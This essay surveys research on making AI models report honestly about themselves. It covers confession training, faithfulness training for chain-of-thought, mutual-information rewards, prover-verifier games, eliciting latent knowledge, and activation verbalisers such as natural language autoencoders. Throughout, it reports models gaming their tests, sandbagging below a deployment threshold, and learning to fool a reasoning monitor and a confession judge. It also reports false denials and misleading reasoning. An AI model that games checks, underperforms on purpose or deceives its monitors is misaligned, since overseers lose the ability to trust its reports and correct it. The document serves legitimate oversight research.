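Suppose a coding agent cheats to pass its tests and earns one point. If it lost that point by admitting it had cheated, it would gain from the admission only if honesty earned more than one point. With separate rewards for the task and the confession, the agent keeps the point and can earn the confession reward as well. However, confession training does nothing to discourage the cheating, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal misconduct, not to prevent it. If a developer later penalised the behaviour that models had confessed to, admitting it could again reduce their reward.

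On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be a tenth if it broke its instructions in 44% of cases or half if it did so in 8.8%.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model admitted at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations. It also gives combined results for five tests of hallucination:

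| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the remainder. Among the cases they cover, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations but also falsely confessed after 21% of its answers without hallucinations. A confession raised the probability of a hallucination from 44% to 78%, and the absence of one lowered it to 6%. On average, learning whether the model had confessed provided about 0.43 bits of information about whether it had hallucinated. The absence of a confession was stronger evidence here than a confession, unlike in the earlier example of an agent that admitted 10% of its tampering.

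### Why the model doesn't cheat on the confession too

The judge model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that confessing honestly is usually easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking gets more reward on average. A false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can support a true admission by pointing to the hack. If the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, admitting the hack gets more reward than denying it.

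OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length. In OpenAI's example, the first sentence marked this way has 11 words. As training went on, the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues argue that this happened because the judge can easily confirm a failure once the model has pointed it out.

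Most of the remaining omissions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training can reward a model for reporting facts it has access to, but the training doesn't give it access to facts it has lost or never had.

Barak and colleagues later examined a somewhat improved version of the training. It made a model that had misbehaved more likely to name the instruction it had broken, instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), in which the prompt warned that developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold, so an overseer wouldn't have learned its motive.

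They also gave a monitor either the confession alone or the confession with the chain of thought. On many of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped on some. Many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, which isn't a violation one would expect the model to confess. Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought. But a chain of thought may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession with a fixed format may miss.

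A high admission rate may not last through further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines whether models that already disclose their failures continue to do so under reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. It finds that disclosure could diverge between runs that shared the same earlier training, so a developer would have to measure the admission rate again after the reinforcement learning.

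Models can also make elaborate false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured confession rates for 14 models with implanted quirks, which varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless teacher also falsely confessed to specific, misaligned-sounding goals, whose details came largely from the question.

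### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, score reasoning against the model's own behaviour. If a model chose A because a professor had endorsed it, someone reading its reasoning should be able to predict that it would have chosen B without the endorsement. Their main training procedure is:

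1. Add a cue, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, to a question with two possible answers.
2. Run the model on the question with the cue and without it.
3. Show another model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. Ask it to predict the answer to the version without the cue, and count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times to produce a version that leads to a correct prediction.
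5. Train the model to make faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely, then repeat from the second step.

The procedure penalises reasoning that hides the cue's influence or claims an influence that wasn't there, but it doesn't penalise the model for following the cue.

In one example, a user asks gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion, argued that the offence was minor, and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered no. The reasoning from before training would pass a test that only required the model to mention her opinion, although it gave no sign that her opinion had decided the answer.

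Training raised the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87% on SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. Reasoning that disclosed no influence was weak evidence that there was none before training, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, and much stronger evidence afterward, with a ratio of about 0.13. Asking for faithful reasoning worked less well than training. Even with the best prompt, which described the test in detail, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower than its trained version on G-mean, the square root of Guan and colleagues' g-mean².

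The rewriting step also helps. On one set of questions, training with rewritten reasoning reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to do so. On kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, the scores were 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it.

Training helped much less when a cue argued against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on such cues, its G-mean rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. They suggest that the cause may be language models' known difficulty with negation.

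They also trained models on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The improvements were small. On SNLI, reading the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On two other datasets, predictions improved only because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to these general changes, nor did training on the general changes carry over to cues. The trained models had learned to disclose particular kinds of influence, which is useful to an overseer, but they hadn't learned to explain themselves faithfully in general.

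### Explanations checked by experiment

Researchers can obtain correct answers about a model's internal computation in a similar way, by altering the computation and recording what happens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of such experiments as training data. If T(M,q) is the experimental answer to question q about model M, the loss is

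−log p(T(M,q) | q),

where p is the probability the explaining model gives to that answer. The loss is small when the explaining model considers the experimentally correct answer likely.

In one task, the model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to say whether the output will change and what it will become. In another, it has to say what would happen to a multiple-choice answer if the researchers removed a hint. Only exact matches count in these results:

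| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6%. Its answers about its own behaviour were therefore almost useless here, though a moderate amount of training could make them fairly accurate.

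Li, Guo and colleagues attribute part of the trained Qwen model's lead over Llama to privileged access, but the results of their third task complicate this explanation. In that task, a model had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction, for example "city names". When the directions came from Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have.

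The trained copy also describes the original model, not itself. An overseer could keep the original in use and question the copy, but would need to make a new copy whenever further training changed the original. Li, Guo and colleagues say that in high-stakes situations, overseers must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods. They also warn that models that understand themselves better may be better at deception.

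### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The mutual-information reward of Anwar and colleagues needs neither correct answers nor a judge. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 reasoning texts, z₁ to z₁₆, each followed by an output. For an output o that followed reasoning z, the estimate is

log π(o | z, x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x)],

where π is the model's probability for the output. The estimate is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average of the 16. If its probability is 0.08 after its own reasoning and averages 0.02 across them all, the estimate is log 4, or 2 bits. If every text makes the output equally likely, it is zero. Because the output's own reasoning is one of the 16, the estimate can't exceed 4 bits. Anwar and colleagues divide it by the output's length, so that longer outputs don't earn more, then scale and cap it.

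They tested the reward on small Qwen models in environments with deliberate loopholes:

- In the coding environment, the model sees two tests and earns the reward for passing them, while a hidden third test checks whether the code solves the problem in general.
- In the mathematics environment, the checker accepts the right answer or any negative number.
- In the Lean environment, the model translates a mathematical statement into a formal language, and any translation that compiles earns the reward, even one that states something trivial.

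On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when training rewarded only performance on the task. The model wrote working that looked genuine, then exploited the loophole in its output. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor that read the reasoning made the reasoning more misleading in all three environments. In the coding environment, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

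Adding the mutual-information reward kept the monitor accurate. The model gradually stopped cheating on the coding tasks, never started cheating on the mathematics tasks, and cheated less on the Lean tasks. On coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as when training used the correct labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict. These demonstrations used small models, which the researchers had steered towards the loopholes by training them on examples of cheating or putting hints in the prompt.

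Reasoning that looks complete can still mislead a monitor. After the mathematics models were trained, GPT-5.4-mini scored their reasoning from 0 to 4 for how fully it explained the answer. The reward for satisfying the monitor raised this score from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the monitor less accurate.

A model could also earn the mutual-information reward by copying its output into its reasoning. A monitor reading that reasoning would learn nothing beyond the output. Copying earns a reward only if the other reasoning texts make the output less likely, so it earns none when all 16 lead to the same short answer.

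Anwar and colleagues found no copying in their main experiments, so they tried to provoke it in GPT-OSS-120B on science questions by telling the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose by about a quarter. They don't consider that rise in information meaningful, and an automated judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases. But the model was right more than 80% of the time, so most runs on a question probably gave the same answer, and copying would have raised the reward only slightly. Programs vary more from run to run, so coding tasks would be a harder test.

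### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. The verifier learned from new deceptive solutions in each round of training.

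The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

Counterfactual simulation training also scores text by what another model can do with it, but its simulator uses the text to predict the behaviour of the model that wrote it. The verifier checks whether a solution is right, and a clear, correct solution doesn't have to describe how the model found it.

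### A reporter that says what people would believe

All of these methods could fail on questions that overseers can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault where an AI system controls the machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans would lose the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To forecast the camera's picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, which the picture doesn't show.

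The obvious remedy is to add a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the plan. Their answers match in training because people are right in every training case. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, though, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

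Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

A coding agent could learn to report what the developer would conclude from the code and the logs. It would admit to editing a test file, because the developer would find the edit, but it would not mention a flaw the developer would miss. The agent would appear honest in any test where the developer knew the right answers.

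The argument shows only that this kind of training could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. They also find it plausible that training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

### Which methods answer the objection

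In a comment on Barak and colleagues' article, a reader applies the objection to confessions. A model may have learned to say what a person would say after looking at the easily visible signs. If it confesses only to something minor, the judge will find that claim as hard to check as the original work. Barak and colleagues' own reasoning implies the same limit, because an admission gets more reward than a denial only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. If the judge accepts 90% of true admissions, but the misconduct is so well hidden that the judge accepts 98% of false denials, the model gets more reward by denying it.

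The word-count experiment is some evidence that confession training can teach a model to do more than report what the judge believes. The judge often believed that the letters followed the instructions, and the model still admitted that they didn't. But a miscount is easy to confirm once someone points it out. Confessions therefore answer the objection for misconduct that is hard to find but easy to demonstrate, as long as the model can't reliably predict which denials will succeed.

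Another commenter is more hopeful, arguing that training mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has, and that a tendency toward honesty may be strong enough to survive some wrong rewards. Someone pointed out in reply that the wrong rewards aren't random. Any reward for telling the truth also rewards saying what a person would believe, and when people are mistaken, the model earns the reward only by saying what they would believe.

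Counterfactual simulation training and Li, Guo and colleagues' method answer the objection more directly, because their correct answers come from experiments on the model. A report of what people would guess therefore scores worse in training whenever people guess wrong. The trained reports of decision weights described earlier share this advantage. All three methods assume that a model trained on questions with experimental answers will also be accurate on questions without them. Hase and Potts's results support this for new datasets and new cues of a similar kind, but not for larger changes. The methods also teach models to report on their own behaviour and computation, whereas the question about the diamond concerns the outside world.

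Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, so it addresses the objection only if what the verifier learns from them generalizes to problems nobody can check. The mutual-information reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is true. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy it by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor represents. Reasoning could likewise be highly informative about an agent's output and still omit a flaw that the overseer can't see.

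A developer can create more questions with known answers by planting flaws that reviewers would miss, then reward the model for reporting them. A human simulator, a model that reports what reviewers would believe, would fail to report these flaws. The developer would still have to assume that the model treats unplanted flaws the same way, which is doubtful if it can recognise the planted ones.

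## Translating activations into text

Developers who train an agent to report honestly still rely on the agent's own words. Researchers can instead have a second model describe the agent's activations in text. Anthropic used such a tool to check Mythos 5.1's false claim that it had run code for a browser game. This method doesn't depend on the agent being honest, but the developer then has to decide whether to believe the second model.

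### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made the compressed version ordinary English. They trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models by repeating these steps:

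1. Run the target model on some text and record its activation h at one token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Insert h into the prompt of a verbaliser, a copy of the target model, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description z, consisting of four or five short snippets.
3. Give z, without h, to a reconstructor, another copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. It turns the description into a vector, r(z).
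4. Measure the squared distance ‖h − r(z)‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small distances.

The researchers score an NLA by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ error of guessing the average).

The three NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.75, the text removes three-quarters of the error.

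This training makes the text carry information because the text is the reconstructor's only input. If the verbaliser wrote the same description every time, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average activation, and the score would be zero. The two models also share a reward, like the players in Lewis's signalling game, so vague descriptions don't increase the verbaliser's reward.

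But as in Lewis's game, any shared code earns the full reward, whether or not it is English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point.

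The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true, either. Suppose the verbaliser names the same king whenever a passage concerns a certain Korean dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that the name indicates the dynasty, and reconstruction then works equally well whether or not the passage mentions the king. This is the central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

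### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information to expect. The descriptions improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that NLAs improve with training but not that an overseer needs them.

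The descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code, since paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But their writing quality declined steadily.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the target had read, and further training didn't reduce the rate. One included the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. All these checks concern the input text, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the target's plans or beliefs is true.

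In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that the reward depends little on a single detail. He used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to test whether each description's reconstruction was closer to the real activation than an alternative description's. It was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative differed by one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it was closer in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Altering one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

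The 60.2% success rate may be slightly too low, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If 30% of the claims were false before they were altered, and the NLA did no better than chance on those, its success rate on the rest would be about 65%, which is still a poor basis for trusting a detail.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can edit a description to test whether the decoded content is connected to what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and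 steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended rhyme, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective steering directions, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. A "mouse" direction could produce a mouse even if the model hadn't planned on a rabbit. But earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found the same planning using other methods.

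In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. The system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after random steering.

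Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering may have worked like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the result would show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. The original behaviour was also fragile and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

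### What NLAs found in audits

NLAs have been most convincing when their descriptions led researchers to evidence they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response.

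Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. The researchers decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic either lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged.

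These comparisons suggest that the descriptions track some difference between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld note that this difference could be how artificial the prompt looks, which wouldn't require the model to believe anything about being tested. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, and the NLA produced descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion even for tokens next to where it was written.

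### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. This lets an overseer ask a specific question instead of relying on a general description. The researchers know the right answers because they wrote the target's instructions. If they told the target to talk like a pirate, for example, they can ask about its tone.

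*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples. Its oracles learned to answer questions about instructions, classify text from its activations, and predict the words before or after a passage. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets, including some that had learned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. When models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompted the model.

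Oracles often guess because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that small changes in wording could move scores by about ten percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer. If they had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 thought the user was Russian, the oracle could have given a plausible yes without finding anything in the activations. To reduce this risk, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having a model write out the activation's content without reference to any question.

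### Whose knowledge the description conveys

A verbaliser could also answer correctly without revealing anything new about the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined a common test that asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. A verbaliser trained with LatentQA averaged 64% when reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the same as Llama 3.1 8B given only the prompt and the question. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser scored 61%, and the model given only the text scored 68%.

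The researchers then trained a model to recover the prompt from the activations. Answering from this recovered text worked about as well as using the verbaliser on most of the tasks. A verbaliser could therefore pass such tests by inferring the target model's prompt and answering from its own general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the target model facts about fictional people. The prompts contained a person's name but none of the facts. In one version of the data, the facts fitted the name, so a person's country could be guessed from their name. A second version shuffled the facts between people, and a third used invented countries, foods and so on.

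| What the target had learned | Country, from the text alone | Country, from activations | Favourite music, from the text alone | Favourite music, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the name | 36% | 72% | 9% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Invented facts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser did well only when a stereotype would have led to the right answer. When it read activations from the target that had learned shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones.

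The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not the target. The verbaliser then gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the training data had at most ten possible answers per question. But even a lucky guess must have come from the verbaliser, because the target had never seen the invented names.

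These results show that an overseer can't assume a verbaliser's answer is a reading of the target just because it is fluent and plausible. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and fairly narrow training, so they don't establish that activations never yield anything more.

Karvonen and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the paper by rebuilding the test with shuffled facts. Fully trained oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Accuracy was still low, but the target models may not have stored the facts in an easily readable form. The target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer.

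The objection also does not apply to the secret-word results, since the word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and decoded the difference with an NLA, which revealed the word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two versions share, including information about the prompt, so a verbaliser that only recovered the prompt would have little left to recover.

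The critique complicates one of Anthropic's best results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed flaws in the models that score responses during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a made-up Oxford study. With an NLA, the auditor could find this cause without seeing the training data, and some descriptions even mentioned the study. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too. Whether the information came from the activations or the verbaliser may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters more to an overseer who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote a particular sentence.

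### What a model is able to put into words

Some of a model's states may be hard for either the model or a verbaliser to describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find states that the model is ready to talk about. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h would affect the final layer at the current token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

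J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h.

Gurnee and colleagues multiply an activation by J and convert the result into scores for vocabulary words. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, lists words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The states it identifies are a small part of what the model represents, but the model also uses them for complicated reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic, could recall simple facts, but it struggled with harder reasoning.

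In some safety tests, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. Removing the states behind those words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't. This is better evidence than a matching description alone, because it shows that the states affected what the model did.

If most of a model's features lie outside this set, even an honest self-report will omit most of the computation. The omitted part may matter less for deliberate plans than for habits and automatic judgements, which can also influence an answer. The set's boundary is approximate. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Training can also extend what a model reports, as Ferrara found with altered activations. Verbalisers may have similar limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues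 warn that an NLA might fail to describe a hidden trigger that other techniques can detect.

### Checking a particular report

A developer could apply an NLA to the tokens where the coding agent writes "I changed no tests". If descriptions of several tokens refer to an edited test, the agent probably had information that contradicted its report. This would be evidence against the innocent explanation that the agent had lost track of the edit. Descriptions that match the report are weaker evidence that the report is sincere, because the activations also encode the sentence the agent has just written, and the NLA may be repeating that sentence.

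The developer would first need to try the NLA on reports already known to be true or false. Suppose it indicates an edited test in 40% of false reports and 4% of true ones. If 10% of reports are false, a positive result raises the probability of a false report to 53%, while a negative one lowers it only to 6.5%. The developer also has to choose which tokens to decode. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so decoding every token is impractical in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

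Stated reasons are harder to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested two released NLAs on models that answered survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier that read the NLAs' descriptions identified the model's answer with a score of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. It could often identify the direction of the pressure too, but it scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. For one of the models, a probe on the same activations scored 0.86 on this when the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, so the descriptions had left out information that was in the activations.

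Sood also added a sentence to the descriptions stating whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. A true sentence helped reconstruction no more than a false one, which suggests that NLA training did not reward the verbaliser for including this information. An automated reader may also miss evidence that is present. Sood planted a unique word in every description of a swayed answer, then asked a language model to pick the swayed case from each pair. It was right only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other.

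If the coding agent writes that it left the tests alone "because you asked me to", an NLA might confirm that the agent's activations contained both the request and the decision without showing that the request caused the decision. The developer could learn more by removing the request, running the agent several times, and checking whether it still leaves the tests alone.
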